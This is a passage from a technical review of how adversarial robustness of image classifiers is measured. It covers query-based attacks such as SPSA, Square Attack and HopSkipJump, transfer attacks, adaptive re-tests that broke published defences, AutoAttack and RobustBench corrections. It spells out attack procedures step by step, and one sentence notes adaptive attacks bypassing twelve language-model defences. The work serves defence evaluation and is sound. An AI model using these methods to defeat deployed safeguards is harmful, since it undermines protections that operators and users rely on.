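The network had no defence, so any accuracy above zero in this table is a failure of the attack. On CIFAR-10, SPSA cut a VGG-like network's accuracy from 94.5% to below 5% with only 2,048 evaluations. The main experiments used 8,192 estimates per step and up to 100 steps, or up to 1.6 million queries per image by the formula above.

Unlike an exact gradient, SPSA doesn't need the model's weights, and it can average out a jagged loss surface because it measures the change in margin over a finite distance δ. If the scores are flat over a distance greater than δ, however, SPSA provides no more information than PGD does.

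### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, gave up estimating gradients and used random search. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack works like this:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe up or down by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, pick +ε or −ε at random and apply that change to the whole square, replacing the earlier change there.
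4. Query the network. Keep the new picture if the margin has fallen, and otherwise return to the old one.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the network makes a mistake or the queries run out.

In Square Attack, the first square covers 5% of the image, and its area halves eight times over 10,000 queries. The side shrinks from 50 pixels to 3 on a 224×224 image, and from 7 to 1 on a CIFAR image. Each step takes one query and can change a whole block of pixel values by up to 2ε, so the search can cross flat or jagged regions of the loss that stop gradient-based attacks.

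The team tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures at ε = 0.05, using three convolutional networks with standard training. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The median for VGG-16 was one query, so the initial stripes were usually enough. These counts are far below the 301,056 queries needed for one full gradient, but the networks had no defence. Against networks adversarially trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the team allowed 20,000 queries in each of 50 restarts, or up to a million per picture.

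The attack uses squares because they contain more complete positions of a convolutional filter than other rectangles of the same area, and an attacker can disturb a filter's output most by changing every pixel it covers. With 36 pixels and a 3×3 filter, a 6×6 square contains 16 complete positions, a 4×9 rectangle 14, a 3×12 rectangle 10 and a 2×18 strip none. Squares also worked best in experiments on ResNet-50, where the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels.

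Figures in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) suggest that Square Attack does only slightly worse on a transformer than on a ResNet. Within 1,000 queries at ε = 0.05, it fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 99.5% of ImageNet pictures and an undefended vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 97.9%. Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients from queries, succeeded on 87.1% and 76.5% respectively. An evaluator who ran only Bandits would have found the transformer more robust by over ten percentage points, but most of that gap was probably due to the attack.

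### Attacks that use only the predicted class

Decision-based attacks start from a picture that the network already mislabels, such as random noise or a photograph of something else, and move it towards the original. The Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge published in 2018, does this with a random walk. Each step moves the picture in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original the same, then moves it slightly closer. The attack keeps the result only if the network still mislabels it, so the picture follows the boundary between two classes as it approaches the original.

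HopSkipJump, published in 2019 by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright, replaces most of the random walk with an estimated direction:

1. Find the class boundary by binary search on the line between the mislabelled picture and the original. Ten queries locate it to within 1/1,024 of the line's length.
2. Add small random changes u to the boundary point and query each result. Record +1 if the network mislabels it and −1 if it does not.
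3. Average the changes u, each multiplied by its +1 or −1. The result points approximately straight into the mislabelled region.
4. Take a step in that direction, halving it until the network mislabels the new picture, and return to the first step.

Both decision-based attacks look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the evaluator then counts the images for which that change is within the budget. The attacks use only the predicted class, which depends on which logit is largest, so extreme confidence does not block them. But each query shows only whether the network misclassified the image, not how close it came, so these attacks usually need more queries than score-based ones. They also need consistent labels, and a randomized network's label near the decision boundary can change between queries, which can make both the binary search and the estimated direction unreliable.

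### Published scores that fell

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues re-tested four defences and one adversarially trained network. They used 1,000 images for each except PixelDefend, for which they had the resources to test only 100. They limited perturbations to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
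| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75%, transfer attack | 10%, SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15%, transfer attack | 0%, SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36%, transfer attack | about 1%, averaged gradients |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75%, transfer attack | 0%, PGD |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47%, PGD | 51%, SPSA |

SPSA caused two of the four collapses. Its result for PixelDefend is close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with BPDA, a repaired gradient attack, so two very different methods provide evidence that the defence adds little. Gradient attacks that targeted the entire defended system broke the other two defences.

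On the adversarially trained network, SPSA did worse than PGD and broke only 0.2% of pictures that PGD had not. The team called this far from conclusive, but it fits the view that PGD was nearly as good as any attack on that network. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, a 2019 paper on adversarial training with unlabelled pictures, used the same check. It reported 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA for its strongest model, and took the similarity as evidence against gradient masking. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a network from that paper, possibly a different one, at 56.0% under AutoAttack. If the networks are comparable, the PGD accuracy was about five points too high, and SPSA could not reveal this because it was the weaker attack.

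*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) found much larger errors using an attack on networks built from piecewise linear parts, such as the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of pictures into a huge number of regions and is linear within each. Finding the nearest adversarial example within one region is a convex problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. The attack solved this problem for up to 500 regions from each starting point, choosing them at random near the best adversarial example so far. The largest network had over 2.8 million units, 280 times as many as an earlier version of the attack could handle. The attack needs the network's weights, and is gradient-free only in the sense that it does not follow the gradient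 of a loss. It doesn't carry over directly to transformers, because self-attention is not piecewise linear.

The team attacked nine networks under ℓ2 budgets, three each for MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The most striking result came from an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, PGD left 53.6% accuracy even with 10,000 restarts, while the new attack left 3.2%. Andriushchenko and colleagues later reduced accuracy to 16.7% with a single run of Square Attack on an MNIST network from the same source. Because the network had been trained for a different norm, there was no reason to expect ℓ2 robustness, but the PGD result made it look robust. The new attack had no such advantage on CIFAR-10, where it came within 0.6 points of the best result on average. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient attack that searches for the smallest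 successful change, came within 0.4.

Measured accuracy can vary as widely between gradient-free attacks as between gradient attacks. On the same MNIST network at an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 2.4% accuracy under Square Attack, 32.4% under Bandits, 75.8% under SimBA and 94.9% under SignHunter, all with 10,000 queries. SignHunter tries only changes of equal size at every pixel value, which is a poor use of an ℓ2 budget. The researchers also tested logit squeezing, a defence that penalises large logits, on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. One run of PGD left 27.0% accuracy and Bandits left 27.7%, so estimating the gradient from queries was no better than computing it. Square Attack left 7.2%. PGD with 100 restarts left 1.7%, so the gradients were useful from some starting points.

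Restarts help Square Attack too. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack for a network with the k-winners-take-all defence. Combining one run of a gradient attack with 30 runs of Square Attack lowered this to 7.4%. AutoAttack already includes Square Attack, so having a gradient-free attack in the suite was not enough to reveal the lower accuracy.

### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a source network whose weights they know, without querying the target, and then submits them to the target. Networks trained for the same task often share weaknesses, so many of these examples fool the target too. If they fail, the target may be robust, or its weaknesses may differ from those of the source.

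The guided denoiser in the 2018 re-test shows how much a transfer attack can overestimate robustness. This defence cleans the image with a second network before classifying it, and it had won a public competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know the defence. Its accuracy was 75% on adversarial examples computed on the classifier without the denoiser, but 0% when PGD was run through both networks. Although the source and target shared a classifier, they were not similar enough for the attack to transfer well, because the denoiser changed which perturbations caused errors.

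An attacker can improve the source by training it to imitate the target. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tried this on nine defences published from 2018 onwards, using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. In the simpler version, they trained the source on the original training pictures and labels. In the adaptive version, they replaced the original labels with those the defence assigned. They repeated the adaptive version with between 1% and 100% of the training pictures, ran six gradient attacks on each source and tested the resulting images on the defence.

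Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network. The attacks never used the defended networks' weights, so an attacker who had them might do better still. The team left out attacks that rely only on queries, partly because masking can disable those that use scores and randomness can disable those that use only the label. The re-test covered many kinds of defence, but only on convolutional classifiers.

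*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) provides the broadest evidence among these studies on transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. It covers 36 ImageNet architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The transfer experiments used four small architectures as sources (three convolutional networks and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger ones as targets, of which only ViT-Base was a transformer. The table gives average target accuracy on 2,000 images at a perturbation budget of 16/255, with each figure covering 32 pairs of networks.

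| Source | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Transfer attacks were much stronger when the source network was adversarially trained. Against an adversarially trained target, using such a source instead of an ordinary one lowered the target's accuracy by 35 points. Adversarially trained sources were also stronger for transfer between convolutional networks and in both directions between convolutional networks and transformers, with a minor exception for transfer between transformers. When both networks were adversarially trained, the target's accuracy averaged 9.0% for transfer between convolutional networks and 12.0% for transfer between transformers.

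The proposed explanation is that adversarial training makes networks rely on features that other networks also use. In one example, an ordinary DenseNet responded mainly to the texture of an ostrich's feathers and to the background, while the adversarially trained version responded to the head, body and legs. Changes that disrupt an animal's shape should fool more networks than changes that disrupt a texture only one network relies on. A few example pictures are weak evidence for this. Attacks could also transfer well between closely related networks without adversarial training, as they did from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base.

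How well adversarial examples transfer depends on the attack as well as the source model. Awad and colleagues tested momentum integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over 20 versions of the image, from almost black to full brightness. It also carries part of each step's direction into the next. They found that its examples transferred between convolutional networks and transformers better than those made with PGD. A PGD transfer test across network families can therefore fail because its examples are too specific to the source model.

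The size of the effect at ordinary budgets remains uncertain because the networks were trained against changes of 2/255 and then attacked with changes of up to 16/255. An adversarially trained DenseNet121 had only 8.1% accuracy under direct PGD at 5/255, so it had almost no robustness left to lose at 16/255. The experiments also used only one transformer as a source and another as a target, so they cannot show how transformers in general behave.

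### The restricted hidden space defence

*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a defence that adds a term to the training loss. The term pulls the internal features of each class towards a common centre and pushes the centres of different classes apart, at several depths of the network. The reasoning is that if the classes are far enough apart, a small change to an image cannot move its features from one class to another. With adversarial training added, a ResNet-110 with this defence had 91.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 46.7% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03.

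The paper offered three checks as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. Multi-step attacks did more damage than single-step attacks. Accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew, and reached zero when the budget was unlimited. Transfer attacks did less damage than attacks using the network's own gradients. In the main transfer test, which used a standard VGG-19 as its source, the defended network still labelled 88.8% of the pictures correctly.

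RobustBench now lists the defence at 0.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, on a ResNet-110 with a clean accuracy of 89.2%. The difference in clean accuracy suggests that this is not the network that scored 46.7%, but it has the same architecture and defence. The leaderboard doesn't show which of AutoAttack's four attacks caused the drop, so it can't be attributed to Square Attack.

The transfer test could not have ruled out masking. Gradient attacks on the defended network did more damage than examples from VGG-19, but both could be weak, and both were. The paper's own results already pointed to better sources:

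| Source of the PGD examples | Accuracy of the defended network |
|---|---|
| Standard VGG-19 | 88.8% |
| Adversarially trained VGG-19 | 72.5% |
| Network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues | 71.7% |
| The defended network itself | 49.1% |

Examples from either adversarially trained source lowered accuracy by at least 16 points more than examples from the standard VGG-19. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet six years later. The comparison with other defences was doubtful too. The network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues scored 52.7% on the VGG-19 examples, although their paper reported 86.0% in a similar transfer test. This baseline may have been weaker than the published network, or it may have been tested differently.

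The PGD attack was also short. Mustafa and colleagues used ten steps of size ε/10, so each pixel value could move by at most ε in total. The budget allows values from ε below the original to ε above it, so a value that started near one end of that range could only reach about the middle. The researchers also tried an adaptive version that attacked the new loss term along with the usual one, but it used the same kind of search and lowered accuracy by only two points, to 44.8%.

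### Defences that mislead query attacks

Some recent defences protect networks that people can reach only through an online service. They change the scores that the service returns but not the predicted class. This makes the attacker's search harder, but the network still makes the same mistakes, so its true robust accuracy does not change.

An early design called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) reverses the apparent direction of progress. Its first version replaces the true margin m with

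m′ = 2τ⌊m/τ⌋ + τ − m

where τ is a constant and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 4, a true margin of 7 appears as 5, and a true margin of 5 appears as 7. An attacker who finds a better picture, with a margin of 5 instead of 7, sees the margin rise and throws the picture away. Anyone who knows about the trick can simply accept rises instead of falls, so the designers of AAA switched to a wavy curve that misleads in both directions.

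In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) defeated much of that protection with a simple change to the attack. The attacker lowers the apparent margin until progress stops, then raises it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. This reduced accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their own defence breaks the curve into many short, disconnected pieces, so that a lower apparent margin sometimes means the attacker is closer to success and sometimes means the attacker is further away. They note that this defence has no effect on robustness to attacks that use only the predicted class.

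The gradient confusion defence (Javeri et al., 2026) searches for scores to return that are close to the true ones but whose apparent gradient points as far as possible away from the true gradient. The table gives the success rate of Square Attack at ε = 0.05, with at most 1,000 queries per image.

| Network | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 30.7% |
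| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 97.9% | 33.8% |

An evaluator who ran only this test would conclude that the ResNet-18 resists attack on 69% of the pictures it normally classifies correctly. Nothing new would hinder PGD on the unchanged network. This is the reverse of gradient masking, because the gradients still work and the gradient-free attack overstates robustness.

The query limit accounts for some of the apparent protection. Javeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often the altered scores lead a random search to the wrong decision about a step. For very small steps, the bound approaches the angle between the true and apparent gradients divided by 180 degrees. Many of the angles they measured were near 50 degrees, which gives an error rate of at least 28%. If the error rate stays well below 50%, the search still tends to move in the right direction, but more slowly, and 1,000 queries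 may be too few to reveal its progress.

Randomness can also defeat Square Attack, as it does in some randomised ensembles. If a defence only rewrites scores, an evaluator who has the network can avoid the problem by running Square Attack on the original scores.

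## Published defences re-tested with adaptive attacks

Researchers build an adaptive attack by reading a defence's code, working out which part stops the standard attacks and designing a way round it. Since 2018, several teams have tested batches of published defences this way. Most teams chose which defences to attack, so the share that failed is a poor estimate of how often defences fail in general. The results are more useful as examples of how evaluations go wrong.

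### Nine defences from one conference

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, which kept them from choosing only easy targets. They attacked each defence within the threat model of its own paper, so a successful attack would refute that paper's claim.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy left |
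|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

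Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.031, except for cascade adversarial training, where it was 0.015.

The input transformations included JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from patches of other images. Their designers had measured over 60% accuracy and considered it crucial that attackers could not predict the random choices. An attack that averaged over those choices (EOT) and replaced the transformation with a smooth step (BPDA) reduced accuracy to 0%. Local intrinsic dimensionality, a statistic for detecting adversarial examples, failed even without an adaptive attack. It missed examples computed on the classifier without the detector, as long as the classifier was very confident in the wrong label.

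Defense-GAN replaces each picture with a similar one from a generative network. The team that re-tested it found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, so a perfect version of the defence would have 0% accuracy against them. The real version finds the replacement imperfectly, which disrupts the attack, and only 45% of attempts succeeded.

Both defences whose claims held up were forms of adversarial training. Cascade adversarial training had claimed only 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget where the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70%, so its claim may have held up mainly because it was modest.

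### Thirteen defences, most with adaptive tests of their own

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers tried adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They then picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and circumvented all of them with well-known techniques. They reported on every defence they had picked, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results. Their notes describe three of the thirteen papers as having no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks, so "nearly all" is a little generous for this sample.

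The percentages below are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, unless the table gives something else.

| Defence | How it works | Earlier figure | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds Are Odd | Rejects pictures whose logits shift too much under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | None detected |
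| Generative classifier | Models how pictures of each class arise | Above 0% even at 25/255 | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the picture first | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed (MNIST) | A median of 14.8 changed pixels is enough |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Picks the nearest of several fixed centres | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 57% | Under 5% |
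| Diverse ensemble | Trains several networks to disagree on the wrong classes | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| Mixed-precision ensemble | Takes a vote among networks with coarse and fine numbers | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency | Compares the transcript of part of a recording with the whole | Adaptive attack often failed (speech) | Every attack succeeded |
| Mixup inference | Blends the picture with random others | About 57% | 43.9% |
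| ME-Net, adversarially trained | Drops pixels and reconstructs them | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains one detector per class | 55% | 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Rejects pictures by their response to noise and to attack | 8.5% of PGD attacks succeeded at 0.1 | Every attack succeeded |

Three defences in the table still have substantial accuracy, and all three use adversarial training. Mixup inference's network scored 42.5% without the blending, so the defence added almost nothing. ME-Net's 32% is below the 40% or more that the same ResNet-18 reaches with adversarial training alone, and the 37% in the next row is also below ordinary adversarial training. ME-Net may still add a little robustness by itself. A version without adversarial training kept 15%, and the team could not reduce the accuracy of its classifier alone below 10%, even though that classifier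 was trained only on damaged and reconstructed images.

### Why the designers' own adaptive tests missed this

Some papers tested a defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it to the new defence. ME-Net used BPDA, which suited its reconstruction step, but computed each gradient from a single random choice of dropped pixels. Averaging 40 gradients per step lowered accuracy from 50% to 32%. Mixup Inference averaged only the final results of several failed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the defence's blending of inputs in the attack, so that every gradient accounted for it.

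Other attacks simply stopped too early. The diverse ensemble had faced ten steps of size ε/10, the same short search that Mustafa and colleagues had used. The team kept the original code and strengthened the attack in stages:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
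| Adding an attack that starts far away and follows the class boundary inwards | 5% |
| Repeating that attack | 0% |

A published 48% thus became 10% with larger and more numerous steps alone, before anyone had adapted the attack to the defence.

An attack can also maximize the wrong quantity. In asymmetrical adversarial training, each class has a detector that scores the picture. The system chooses the class with the highest score but rejects the picture if that score is too low. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, which makes no progress if all ten scores rise equally and the correct class stays on top. Their loss was therefore not what Tramèr and colleagues call consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues' replacement attack raised the score of one wrong class until it exceeded all the others and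 the system accepted the picture, then repeated this for each remaining wrong class. It reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

Attacks on defences that detect adversarial examples need a different goal. Ordinary PGD makes the network abnormally confident, and attacks that look for the smallest change stop unusually close to a class boundary, so a detector such as The Odds Are Odd can detect both. The team therefore recorded the logits of an unaltered picture from another class and searched for a change to the input that would reproduce them, so that a statistic computed from the logits would look normal. When the attack also averaged over the detector's noise, it fooled the classifier every time and the detector flagged nothing.

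Coding problems accounted for the rest. The error-correcting defence passed its outputs through a squashing function, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, which ruined the gradient numerically. Breaking it mainly required removing the unnecessary operations. The code for Turning a Weakness into a Strength left out the sign function in ℓ∞ PGD, both in the attack and in the detector.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues also used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve defences of language models, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

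k-winners-take-all, the diverse ensemble, ME-Net and The Odds Are Odd were all tested on ResNets, and the re-tests changed the attack but kept those networks. Their failures are therefore evidence about the effect of changing the attack, far more than about the effect of changing the architecture.

### k-winners-take-all, from claim to failure

k-winners-take-all takes the place of the usual ReLU and sets all but the k largest values in a layer to zero. In the strongest version, k is a tenth of the layer. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values win, so the output jumps. The designers intended this, and wrote that the function "purposely invalidates" the gradient.

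They reported 13.1% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Their gradient attacks ran for 20 to 40 steps, without repeats. They also tried transfer attacks from an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest test available without gradients. But they did not run any attack that queries the defended network itself. Tramèr and colleagues proceeded as follows:

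1. They ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped about without rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck.
2. They plotted the network's margin along a random direction, for changes of at most 0.1% of the pixel range. It stayed nearly flat, jumped, and stayed flat again. A gradient describes the slope of one flat stretch, so it carries no information about the jumps.
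3. They concluded that an attack should measure the slope over a distance much longer than a flat stretch.
4. At each of 100 steps, they drew 20,000 random changes with a standard deviation of 8/255 and averaged the results to get a direction.
5. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

Step 4 takes two million evaluations per picture, slightly more than the largest SPSA attacks by Uesato and colleagues. Its description is also ambiguous, because the text refers to finite differences, which need only the loss, but the printed formula averages gradients taken at the random points. The two methods agree on average for a smooth loss but not for a loss with jumps, because the gradient at each point leaves the jumps out, while a difference between two losses includes them. Finite differences therefore fit the team's diagnosis better, and would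 make this a gradient-free attack.

Adversarial training alone gives a ResNet-18 over 40% accuracy under attack, and adding the k-winners-take-all defence reduced that to almost zero. With the defence in place, the attack used during training could not find the adversarial examples around each picture, so the network never learned to resist them.

### AutoAttack and its first large test

Hand-made attacks take expert time, and few designers attack their own work as hard as a rival would. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built in 2020, avoids both problems. It runs the same four attacks on every defence and counts the pictures that survive all four:

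1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best picture so far.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss pushes the picture towards one chosen wrong class. It does this for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
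3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that takes the picture into each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on over 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without random components, 48 scored lower than reported in their papers, 13 of them by more than ten points. The other model scored 0.03 points higher, and its designers had evaluated it using PGD with 180 restarts.

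On its own, the targeted Auto-PGD attack beat the published figure for 45 of the 49 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. Square Attack did best on MNIST, where it beat the published figure for all nine models.

### Which results survived the change of attack

The table compares eight CIFAR-10 networks from that test. All are WideResNets with 28 or 34 layers and ten times the original width, according to RobustBench.

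| Training method | Published | AutoAttack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% | 3.0 |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% | 3.4 |
| Adversarial training after pre-training | 57.4% | 54.9% | 2.5 |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled pictures | 62.5% | 59.5% | 3.0 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.2% | 34.2% | 23.0 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% | 24.0 |
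| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.4% | 29.3 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.5% | 32.3 |

Architecture cannot explain why some defences had small losses and others large ones, since both groups use nearly the same networks. The use of adversarial training cannot explain it either, because the four methods that collapsed are also variants of it.

For the adversarial interpolation and feature scattering networks, changing Auto-PGD's loss from cross-entropy to the targeted loss lowered accuracy far more than switching to Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The adversarial interpolation network kept 71.4% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, above the published 68.7%, but only 37.5% with the targeted loss. It kept 66.9% under Square Attack, so checking the published figure with that attack alone would have revealed no serious problem. The feature scattering network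 kept 64.4%, 37.3% and 59.1% under the same three attacks, in that order.

In the first four rows, the ranking stayed the same under AutoAttack and the gains barely changed. Training with unlabelled pictures led the method of Mądry and colleagues by 15.5 points both in the papers and under AutoAttack, and TRADES's lead over that method fell from 9.4 points to 9.0. Across all eight rows, the ranking changed greatly. Adversarial interpolation fell from first place to sixth, and from 21.7 points ahead of the method of Mądry and colleagues to 7.6 behind.

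A gain measured with PGD can therefore carry over almost fully to stronger attacks, as long as the method does not also make PGD fail. Checking this requires running a stronger attack at least once per method. The small losses also reflect how thorough the original tests were, because strong attacks in the original paper left fewer weaknesses for Croce and Hein to find.

### A front end that defeats AutoAttack

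AutoAttack was incomplete from the start. For example, the k-winners-take-all network on RobustBench had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and it later fell to 7.4%. FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, did not cause the network to misclassify any image it had labelled correctly. The 0.16% in the re-test with a hand-designed attack was measured on a ResNet-18 rather than a DenseNet-121, so the remaining difference may not be entirely due to the attack.

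Boytsov and colleagues came across a more extreme case when they put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier. The front end is convolutional and fully differentiable, and it has a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained only the front end, for at most one pass through the data at a learning rate of around one millionth. The front end barely changed the picture, and accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed the same. They also built randomised ensembles, which pick one of three such networks at random for each query. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures for classifiers with ordinary training and no real robustness.

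| System | Network | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | ResNet-18 | 0% | 1% | |
| | ViT | 0% | 1% | |
| Single, with front end | ResNet-18 | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| | ViT | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | ResNet-18 | 2% | 76% | |
| | ViT | 1% | 78% | |
| Random ensemble, with front ends | ResNet-18 | 89% | 74% | 3% |
| | ViT | 96% | 81% | 1% |

The front end blocks gradient attacks but not Square Attack, and randomness blocks Square Attack but not PGD. Together they hinder every part of AutoAttack. Combining averaged gradients with Square Attack still left accuracy at 70% for the ResNet and 74% for the transformer, but BPDA, with the identity in place of the front end, reduced it to at most 3%. Results were almost identical for the two network families, and also for the CIFAR-100 versions. On ImageNet, Square Attack was weaker against the transformer, leaving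 a single ViT with a front end at 21% accuracy and a ResNet-18 at 2%.

The scores of 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack come from another variant, a random ensemble of classifiers adversarially trained at a small budget of 2/255. A single network of this kind scored 92.4% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, 41.0% when Square Attack was added, and 15.2% under the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack simply transferred adversarial examples computed without the front end.

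Randomness alone doesn't defeat AutoAttack. The team also built random ensembles from a ResNet-152, a WideResNet and a ViT, all adversarially trained and without front ends. PGD left the ensembles with 64% to 67% accuracy, well above the separate networks' averages of 30% to 52%. AutoAttack left them with 29% to 47%, slightly below those averages, as expected of a sound attack.

### Corrections on RobustBench

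RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by AutoAttack but corrects the score when somebody finds a better attack. For ordinary residual networks, the corrections come from adding one more gradient attack and are tiny, at most 0.13 points on the list as of April 2026. They are much larger for three models that add a component to an existing robust network:

| Added component | Existing network alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best attack |
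|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation, and MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of internal features from their average. Under AutoAttack, these additions appear to raise the scores of all three models, one with a neural ODE block and two with MeanSparse, by 1.0 to 4.7 points. Under the best known attack, all three score 0.6 to 2.4 points below the networks they were built on. Adversarial examples from the original network were enough to reveal the neural ODE model's lower score, and BPDA revealed the lower scores of both MeanSparse models.

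These errors are much smaller than the collapses of 2018 and 2020, but correcting them reverses the conclusion about each component. The comparison is still between upper bounds, so it leaves the claimed gains unsupported without proving that the components do harm.

### Compressing pictures before classifying them

Some defences keep part of their apparent robustness under adaptive attack. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied defences that compress and decompress an image before passing it to an ordinary ImageNet classifier, in the hope that compression discards the attacker's changes. They ran PGD through the whole system and then several adaptive attacks, including BPDA, which treated the compression step as the identity function when computing gradients, and an attack that used the gradients of a separate network trained to imitate the compressor.

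Hyperprior, a learned compressor, appeared to block PGD almost completely. At a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 behind it had 78.8% accuracy, the same as on unaltered images. Replacing the compressor's gradient with random noise barely changed the result, which shows that the gradient had not helped the attack. When the attack used the imitation network instead, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

CRDR, a compressor with a setting for how realistic its output looks, resisted attacks better. At high realism, it fills in plausible detail where compression has removed the original, such as the texture of leaves. A ResNet-50 classifying this output labelled 62% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 34.5% under the strongest attack in the main comparison. At low realism, accuracy under that attack was 16.3%. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism improves robustness and that gradient masking does not explain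 the gain.

But most of those attacks took only ten steps. On a sample of 5,000 pictures, accuracy under PGD with high realism fell from 36.1% after ten steps to 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400, where it had nearly levelled off. High realism still did better than low realism, which ended at 7.7%, but the extra steps had removed almost half of the defence's apparent robustness. The team did not run the other adaptive attacks for that long. In Croce and Hein's test, an adversarially trained ImageNet network kept 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. Putting CRDR in front of networks that were already robust made them worse.

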